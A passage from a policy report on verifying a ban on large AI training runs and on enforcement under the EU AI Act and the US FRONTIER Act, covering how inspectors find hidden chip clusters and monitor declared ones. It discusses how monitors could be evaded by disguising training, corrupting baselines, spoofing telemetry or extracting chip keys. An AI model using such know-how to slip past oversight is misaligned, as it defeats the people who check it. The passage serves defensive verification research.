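The register is weakest for chips that have already been sold. An owner who bought chips through a smuggler has no reason to register them, and nobody recorded their serial numbers at the factory for this purpose. The draft also leaves individual chips and clusters below the limit off the register, and states need only make reasonable efforts to notice when someone is collecting them. Governments could offer to buy unregistered chips or store them at subsidized sites, which would appeal to owners who just want to avoid trouble.

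### Satellite images

Analysts can find large data centers in satellite images without anyone's permission. They look for substations, waste heat and, above all, cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method is reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

That floor is so high that a site just below it could reach the draft agreement's training cap in little more than a day. Analysts can also mistake a data center for another heavy user of electricity, so the draft suggests visiting aluminum smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. Satellites are therefore good for catching a state that leaves a giant data center off its declaration, but of little use for finding anything smaller.

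### Power-grid accounting

Electricity companies may be able to find much smaller clusters. In November 2026, Parshall studied how well an inspector could use US grid data to find clusters of 16 or more chips.

Such a cluster draws about 16 kilowatts for its servers and about 26 in total with cooling. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so an ordinary house is a very unlikely site. A training cluster runs around the clock, so its load is steadier than that of most businesses, which close at night and have an average load of about half their peak. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90% of the peak in a typical month. An inspector could visit every building with such a steady load.

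Power companies can also look for electricity that no customer's meter records. The power entering a line equals the power its customers use plus a small loss, so any remainder points to a hidden load. Using measurements from the Caltech campus, Parshall found that a 26-kilowatt load switching on would stand out at five to seven times the background noise, even in the daytime.

There is a good precedent in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, compared readings from lines and meters and cut the theft by more than 80%.

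The method is much weaker if the cluster shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that a cluster would attract notice if it made up more than a fifth of the site's load, which leaves about 235,000 US sites that could contain 16 chips. Inspectors would have to visit these at random. If a developer uses *k* of *N* possible sites and inspectors visit *n*, the chance that they miss every one is roughly:

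(1 − n/N)^k

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years, *k* is about 131. Inspectors would have to make about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site. That is feasible, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

Smaller violations are harder to catch because they use fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to find one. The draft agreement's cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, which two sites could exceed. By the same formula, finding one of those two would take about 91,000 visits a year, so random visits could not enforce the cap.

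These figures rest on several favorable assumptions. Every visit to the right site has to succeed. If small clusters can also hide in much larger businesses than Parshall's main case allows, the number of visits for 10²⁶ FLOP rises to about 6,700 a year. More efficient chips would make clusters harder to see, and Parshall sets aside sites that generate their own power off the grid. Most importantly, inspectors have to trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government is searching for a private company's cluster, but not when a rival government runs the grid and supplies the data. (Power meters inside declared sites are a different tool, for checking what the chips are doing.)

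### Location checks built into chips

Chips could also help prove their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that comes back within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Inspectors can narrow the area down by using several servers.

A location check can in principle work on a single chip, and it reveals only a rough location, so owners may prefer it to a visit. If many chips stopped answering at once, inspectors would know something was wrong. But Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else. Many existing chips also lack the necessary features, and owners can decline to install an update. According to the draft agreement, checks that could resist a capable state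 will probably take another two to five years to develop. Until then, location checks are more useful against smugglers than against governments. Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to Huang.

### Whistleblowers

A technician or accountant can reveal a cluster of any size, even one that satellites and meters would miss. Rahman argues that whistleblowing suits dispersed training particularly well, since more sites need more people to buy, install and repair the equipment. A reward would encourage them to talk. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports.

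However, there may be fewer insiders than this argument suggests. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two full-time technicians could maintain 130 such sites. Electricians and building staff might also notice something odd, though.

Experts disagree about how much whistleblowers would help against a state. The draft agreement rates them as very useful for international verification at every size above the limit, partly because its drafters expect such a treaty only if many people fear AI. Rahman rates them as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose insiders are hard for a foreign program to reach. A regime should probably assume that Rahman is right, because a state hiding a project can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk.

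### Visits to count hardware

Ultimately, inspectors have to visit sites in person. At a declared site, they can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to check that none leave. A count can detect even one missing chip, but only at a site the inspectors know about. At an undeclared site, a visit confirms or dispels a suspicion raised by another method.

Visits are also the scarcest resource. The United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022, according to Rahman. Parshall's 2,650 visits a year would be about 150 times as many. A government could manage that many within its own borders, but rival states have never accepted anything close to it, so inspectors working between rivals would need to use other evidence to choose the few sites they visit.

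The draft agreement lets anyone own up to 16 H100-equivalents, so inspectors who found a cluster within that limit would still have to show that it was part of a larger run.

### Is 16 chips too strict?

Some readers of the draft agreement have complained that the limit is far too low. They argue that the largest training runs of 2025 did not cause a catastrophe, and that a 16-chip cluster would need 1,000 years or more to repeat one of them, much longer than any ban is likely to last. If the limit only had to ensure that repeating such a run would take 50 years, even with algorithms ten times as efficient, it could be about 64 chips.

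MIRI answers that the limit has to match a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, not the size of the largest runs. A 64-chip cluster would reach that cap in six months, so the disagreement is mostly about the cap.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the cap should be low because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous AI would take. MIRI also expects better algorithms to cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, training that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 10²⁴ FLOP less than six years later. The agreement would restrict research to slow this down, but MIRI wants a margin in case some research continues.

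MIRI also argues against going below 16 chips because a limit at that level would leave nearly all personal computers alone. Very few individuals own that many chips, and MIRI says one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, and MIRI admits that even clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Parshall's results are more encouraging, but only for a cluster on its own meter in a country whose grid data inspectors can trust.

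Raising the limit would not solve the enforcement problem. With 64 chips allowed at each unmonitored site, a dispersed run would need only about a quarter as many sites, and inspectors would have fewer chances to find one.

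## Checking what declared computers are doing

After a data center is registered, inspectors still have to test what its operator says about it. Under a ban on large training runs, an operator might claim that its chips only run finished models, and inspectors can't tell whether that is true by counting the chips.

Inspectors can test an operator's claim about what its computers are doing by putting their own sensors on the power supply, by reading records that the chips keep, or by re-running a sample of the declared work. Sensors and records mostly help to tell training from inference. Re-running needs more cooperation from the operator, but it can also show which model ran.

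### How training differs from inference

A chip running a finished model performs forward passes, each of which computes the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A training step also starts with a forward pass, followed by a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator can shift this energy use around but can't remove it without doing less training.

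A large training run differs from ordinary inference in how the whole building draws power. About once a second, the chips stop computing at full power and wait while they exchange results, and power drops by around 30% during each exchange. Ordinary inference has no such pulse because requests arrive at random and the serving software regroups them at every step (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

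Training also fills a chip's memory differently, because the chip must store the planned changes and the optimizer's figures alongside the weights. Rahman and Tajdari found it useful to measure how quickly memory use rises and levels off at the start of a job.

Network traffic differs even more. A token takes a few bytes, while the changes to a model with 100 billion weights take 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and chips that train together have to exchange them repeatedly. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training as well as to detect it. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but limit the group's outside connection to a speed that can carry tokens and not weight changes. They would not need to see any code. A group of 128 H100s could still train a smaller model on its own. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, it would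 reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days.

### Sensors on the power supply

An operator controls the software on its own chips and could make it report anything. Inspectors can avoid this problem by clamping their own meter around a power cable.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip to identify what it was doing. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models or did one of 25 other jobs. They then built a classifier, a program that sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing. It was 97% accurate, even for models they had left out when building it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update. Power dips then because the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little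 arithmetic.

Putting such a probe on every chip in a large data center would be a lot of work. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one much slower meter on the building's power supply would be enough. Operators keep recordings from real facilities private, so the researchers simulated the power draw. In each simulation, either a large training run or inference took up 90% of the load, and small training jobs made up the rest.

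Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for the rhythm that training produces in the meter's readings. Overheated chips and congested links change the pace of a real run, so the detector allows the rhythm to drift. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each rhythm in each piece, and finds the strongest rhythm that drifts only slowly from one piece to the next. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated observations without the large training run would exceed it. At that setting, the detector caught at least 96% of observations with undisguised training. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% when the pace was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter only needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

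The main weakness is that all the power data are simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training data on published measurements, but they had to design the inference data themselves and haven't checked them against real data. Some permitted work also draws power in pulses. Running a model on thousands of test questions in bulk, for example, may produce a regular cycle without any training. A data center may also use batteries to smooth its load for the benefit of the grid, which would smooth away the pulse, so inspectors would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

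### Comparing a chip with its own baseline

Inspectors can record what the declared work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. That way, they don't have to learn what training looks like or guess how an operator might disguise it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 running a small model of 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including training and several disguises, but built the detector only from recordings of declared work. The detector scores each five-second window by how unfamiliar it is, and an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score too high.

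On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that counted, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That alarm rate is weak evidence about a busy chip, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and served the model for only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but a monitor that averaged 3 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 6.3 false alarms an hour would still have a 5% chance of raising none in that time. So the data can't rule out about 150 false alarms a day on a busy chip.

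The method also depends on an honest and complete baseline. When Kimpson left idling out of the baseline, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip idled. A monitor in that state is useless, but the fault is obvious.

A corrupted baseline can be worse because nothing looks wrong. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors record the baseline, the monitor will treat training as normal. Kimpson used one part of the baseline to set the alarm threshold, at a level that 5% of the windows in that part would exceed. Once training made up about 5% of that part (eighteen five-second windows, or a minute and a half), the threshold had risen to the level of training, and the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It also raised no extra alarms on declared work that might have warned the inspectors.

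Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and make sure no training runs during it. They should also record on several days, because short baselines from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Afterwards they can test the monitor by running training themselves, but it has to resemble the hidden training they are worried about. Kimpson's corrupted monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would not have revealed the corruption.

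### Records kept by the chips

AI chips already measure much of what an inspector wants to know. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine built-in counters on Nvidia chips, including those for power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and traffic to the rest of the computer. Reading such counters doesn't slow the chip down or reveal any weights or training data.

They collected about 117 chip-hours of readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with at most eight chips working together. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier against them. Training spread over several chips was harder to disguise than training on one, because traffic between the chips provided extra clues. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, although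 the experiments used far fewer than 10,000 chips.

These results hold only if the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay those from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a protected path from the counters to the monitor, a signature that proves each reading is fresh, and protection for the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that such tamper-resistant readings do not exist yet.

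A cloud provider controls the computers it rents out, so unlike an outside inspector, it can trust the counters even if it doesn't trust the customer. Telemetry could therefore help enforce domestic rules on cloud customers well before it could help enforce a treaty.

None of the four experiments measured a large training cluster:

| Detector | Source of the data | Result without disguise | Worst result against disguises |
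|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the building's supply (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation | Caught 96–100% of five-minute observations | Caught 27% of observations |
| Classifier for chip current (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One chip | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule for the power dip |
| Baseline of declared work (Kimpson) | One chip | Caught 100% of windows | Caught 99.9% or more, but the disguises did not adapt to the detector |
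| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | One to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | Caught 43–87% when the disguiser had studied the classifier |

Disguising training often made it less efficient. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise in the simulation of a whole building did not slow the chips, but Kimpson and colleagues needed 93% more compute to get an equally good result when they tried it on a small model.

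Future chips could keep more detailed records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would issue "receipts" recording what data each chip processed and how each chip processed it. Together, the receipts would describe how a model was trained or an output was produced. One unsolved problem is how to stop anyone from passing off the results of undeclared computing as training data.

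### Running the work again

Even a perfect detector of training can't tell an inspector which model a chip ran. To find that out, inspectors have to repeat some of the work. The idea goes back to Shavit's training transcripts. In outline, inspectors would check one like this:

1. The operator gives them a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the transcript. The hash doesn't reveal the transcript, but it will no longer match if the operator changes anything in it.
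2. The inspectors choose an interval at random, and the operator supplies the records for it.
3. A computer starts from the weights saved at the beginning of the interval, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

Inspectors can get far with a small sample. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and they re-run *m* of them, their chance of finding at least one false interval is:

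1 − (1 − f)^m

If 1% of the intervals are false, re-running 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, regardless of the data center's size. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance takes about 3,000 re-runs.

An operator who cheats would probably leave the forbidden run out of the records, and re-running the recorded jobs would not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart address this with "compute accounting", in which the operator shows that its verified jobs leave too little chip time for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 285,000, the other 15,000 could do about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP at the rate of 3.46 × 10¹⁹ per chip-day. The site can't have completed a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP that month, but it could have done so over two months with the same amount unaccounted for in each.

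Inference can be re-run as well. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes placing network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, where a group of servers connects to the outside. The taps would send inspectors only hashes of this data, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and ask for the matching data. Sealed computers inside the data center would run the declared model on the recorded input and check that it gives the recorded output. An operator who can't produce the data fails the check. If the output is different, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, and someone has to investigate.

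Re-running an honestly declared computation can also give different outputs, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add the numbers. Cankaya cites the Verde system, which fixes the order and gets identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that inspectors measure how well a permitted computation predicts each token that leaves the building, which doesn't require an exact match. The better the predictions, the less room there is for hidden results among the tokens.

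In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps at the edge of a data center is less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. These taps don't directly prevent hidden work and only make it hard to get the results out, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. Taps inside the data center could capture more of the computation. Baker and colleagues think they would be easier to install between servers, where connections carry around 100 gigabytes a second, than between individual chips, where they carry terabytes. Rival states would also need a place to re-run the work, and both would have to trust it to keep secrets. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult to arrange.

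### How much work a power reading can hide

Re-running can also make a power meter more informative. A meter measures energy, but the same amount of energy can power very different amounts of computation. On Nvidia's A100 chip, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one common format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying.

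An operator could therefore do its declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of the chip's capacity, the most it could hide is:

(h × (r_high − r_low) + b) ÷ r_hidden

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest energy per declared operation are r_high and r_low, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle. In the worst case, *h* is 0.42, and the measured values give:

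(0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. Real operators may be unable to reach this upper limit, but the researchers built a run that hid 41% while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

If inspectors re-run the declared work and measure its energy themselves, the limit drops to about 34%. However, the energy per operation also depends on the chip's clock speed. If inspectors can't observe that speed, the limit is close to 100%, and no method for observing it is ready to deploy. With further assumptions about the hidden work and idle power, the limit falls to 6%. Power meters are therefore much better for detecting a large training run in progress than for measuring how much computing a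 site has done.

### Alarms over a whole day

If 1% of five-minute observations produce a false alarm, a site that is doing nothing wrong will set off about 2.9 a day (288 observations × 0.01). Inspectors watching 1,000 such sites would get about 2,900 false alarms a day. If they visited a site after each one, they would make as many visits in ten or eleven days as the US workplace safety agency makes in a year.

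Inspectors can do much better by waiting for several alarms before they act. A site that trains all day without disguise will set off at least 276 alarms, compared with about three at an innocent site. Suppose inspectors act only when a site sets off at least ten alarms in a day. If the false alarms are independent of one another, an innocent site will reach ten on fewer than one day in 1,000. A disguised run that sets off an alarm in only 8% of observations will still average 23 alarms a day.

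Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible version of this in their simulation of a whole building. They convert each observation into a number that averages 1 at an innocent site and is higher for more suspicious observations. An observation gets a 5 if only 1% of those at an innocent site would look as suspicious, while a typical one gets about 0.7. They multiply these numbers together and raise the alarm when the product passes 1,000, as it would after five 5s in a row. At an innocent site, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspectors watch.

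The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. At that rate, 1,000 sites would produce one or two false alarms a day instead of 2,900. Of the training runs that used the most effective disguise, the test caught 87% within a day, and most of the rest would probably have escaped it indefinitely.

Pooling evidence works only if the errors are random. If a site runs a permitted job with a regular pulse, every observation will count against it and the product will keep growing. Inspectors would have to calibrate the detector on each site's permitted work and keep a list of harmless rhythms. The estimate of three false alarms in 2,000 days also comes from the simulation, and real errors may be more correlated than simulated ones.

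Some alarms will remain, and inspectors need a way to resolve them. They might first ask what the operator declared for the minutes in question and then re-run part of it. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the parties treat every technical fault as a violation, but won't deter anyone if a cheater can blame every anomaly on a fault. The parties should therefore agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm and what evidence will settle it.

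### Whether permitted work is safe

Even if inspectors confirm that a data center only runs finished models, one of those models might be helping someone break into a hospital's network or designing its own successor. A power meter would give much the same readings for these uses as for homework help.

Cankaya likewise argues that knowing totals, such as the amount of compute used for training or the share of chips used for inference, does little to help inspectors tell whether an operator used only approved models or avoided forbidden uses. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, so that inspectors can later check a sample for whatever the rules forbid.

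Inspectors could also have software screen all prompts and outputs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that many AI companies already screen their own traffic for prohibited uses. Adding another prohibited use would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the screening covers all traffic would be much harder. Users can also word a request so that the software misclassifies it.

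An alarm about training doesn't prove that anyone produced a better model. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates.

### Research that needs little compute

MIRI's draft agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, and those restrictions are much harder to check than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days, and their owner would not have to declare them because they fall below the draft's 16-chip limit.

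Power sensors and telemetry would not help much on declared chips either. They can distinguish training from inference, but a realistic ban on research would not ban one and allow the other. An experiment that tests a forbidden idea may look exactly like one that tests a permitted idea.

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting secret research when someone tries to use the results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. A group with a small secret cluster would also want to train its final model on a large cluster, and large clusters are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could review the code of every big training run on declared chips and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This would not stop a group that had enough secret computers for the final run.

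The other methods concern people more than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. For organizations that have declared themselves, it favors automated review of their code and of what they ask AI models to do. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which is few enough to watch. A ban would also discourage most of them, and the paper speculates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

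That advantage may not last. AI systems already do part of the research, and according to the paper, they will probably do much or all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any human experts, so fewer people could report it.

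## Giving inspectors legal powers and acting on their findings

Inspectors need a company's cooperation to put a meter on a power cable, re-run a training job or question an engineer. Some companies will give it voluntarily. To inspect the others, a government needs a law that sets out what inspectors can demand and what happens when they find something wrong.

The European Union has such a law in force. In the United States, Congress is considering a detailed bill and several states have narrower laws, but the federal government otherwise relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. All these arrangements deal with models and their developers, and none creates the chip registers or routine site visits that inspectors would need to find hidden computers.

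### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

- **Article 91:** The office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
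- **Article 92:** If the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.
- **Article 93:** The office can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

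The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the rules for an evaluation. The Commission may appoint independent experts and ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which outside software uses to communicate with a model, or through other technical means, including source code. Each request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

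An evaluator with API access can test how a model responds but can't confirm that the company uses the same model, with the same safeguards, for its own research. Source code and internal records would help an evaluator check this. The article doesn't mention model weights, so an evaluator who wanted to examine them would have to rely on the phrase "further appropriate technical means".

Before demanding access or ordering measures, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behavior. This approach could get results without years of litigation, but only if the promises are specific enough to check.

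The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act sets the 3% maximum for both. The higher figure makes more sense, because a company with something to hide would refuse inspection if the fine for refusing were much lower than the fine for failing.

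The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a withdrawal under these articles by early December 2026, though it may have sent information requests without publishing them. A slow start would be normal. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

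Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

Withdrawing a model is also a limited remedy. A developer that withdraws a model from the EU market can still sell it elsewhere and use it for research outside the EU. If the weights are public, a recall won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

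### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the United States a more detailed procedure, but it is still a bill. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley reported that Representative Subramanyam wanted a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The bill was still pending in committee in early September. Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

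On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The procedure below is from the July text, so details may change.

### Following one assessment

Suppose a very large developer uses a new model to write code for its own research. Under the U.S. House bill, the developer would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge the developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk and how the developer carries it out.

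The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but only narrow ones. If it denied the IVO access to the model's activity logs, for example, the IVO would have to report this as a limit on its work, so that readers would not mistake an incomplete inspection for a clean result.

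The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report would start a short series of deadlines:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
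| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's original report |

The IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the findings before the government sees them. If a new ability invalidates an earlier favorable finding between reports, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident or to check that the developer has made a correction.

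### When a developer ignores the findings

Suppose the IVO reports that nobody is reviewing what the model does in the company's internal systems and recommends a monitoring team. On day 14 the developer replies that it does not intend to hire one. The IVO calls this reply inadequate, and by day 30 the Under Secretary has received that opinion. The public might never learn of the refusal, because the developer has to publish only the IVO's original report, not its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply.

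The July text has no specific penalty for openly rejecting a recommendation. A developer would face fines only for other conduct, such as refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the Under Secretary. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. Large developers must comply with their own risk plans, so a recommendation also becomes enforceable if the developer adds it to its plan. This gives a reluctant developer a reason to leave it out.

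The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified fail to meet the bill's standard, unless the IVO shows that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't carry out. IVOs would therefore have good reason to report problems in writing, even if nobody could make the developer fix them.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The government has much stronger powers if the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO then has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use.

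The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary had issued a final order.

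A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. The bill allows a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and it forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. A Secretary who missed the deadline could therefore lose the power to restrict a model that was still as dangerous.

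A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

Missing the deadline would be more serious because the bill makes this procedure exclusive. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders, but it would also make a drafting mistake in the procedure hard to work around.

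The bill also leaves unclear how much danger would justify an order. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, the definition could cover any such risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A court might instead require harm that is about to happen, as the word "imminent" suggests. The broad reading would let the Secretary act on many bad IVO reports, while the narrow one could prevent action even against a model that had failed every assessment.

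### What the public would see

The developer could redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal information or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". It would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, but the public couldn't obtain them through a freedom-of-information request.

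The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is very broad, since those mechanisms are most of what an IVO examines. In the example above, the developer might black out the whole passage on the missing monitoring team, arguing, perhaps correctly, that it would help attackers find the company's weaknesses. If federal officials, or a state attorney general who had chosen to receive the reports, thought a redaction went too far, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days, but outside researchers could not.

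### What a violation costs

Maximum penalties vary widely. The table below shows them for a developer with $20 billion in worldwide annual revenue and, except for California, a violation lasting 100 days.

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Refusing access for an EU evaluation | $600 million (3% of revenue) |
| Refusing an IVO access under the FRONTIER Act | $100 million ($1 million a day) |
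| Operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement under the FRONTIER Act | $1 million ($10,000 a day) |
| Violating a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $1 billion ($10 million a day), and up to ten years in prison for willful violations |
| Breaking a published safety plan under California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| Declining a voluntary federal review | Nothing |

EU fines increase with a company's revenue, while fines under the FRONTIER Act increase with the length of the violation. For this developer, refusing an IVO would cost as much as the EU maximum after 600 days. A company with ten times the revenue would have to refuse for more than 16 years before its fines reached the EU maximum. To make the American penalty work on the largest companies, legislators could set the daily amount as a share of revenue.

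The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is strangely low. A large developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, could stay off the register for a year for $3.65 million in penalties. Yet a regulator needs the register to know who is responsible for a model. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, a court order to comply, and might argue that the bill's general penalty of $1 million a day also applies. It would be safer for the bill to set the higher penalty explicitly.

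State attorneys general who had opted in could also sue for these penalties, except over breaches of an emergency order. Their cases would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. This would let states enforce the law if the federal government lost interest in doing so.

### The rival outline

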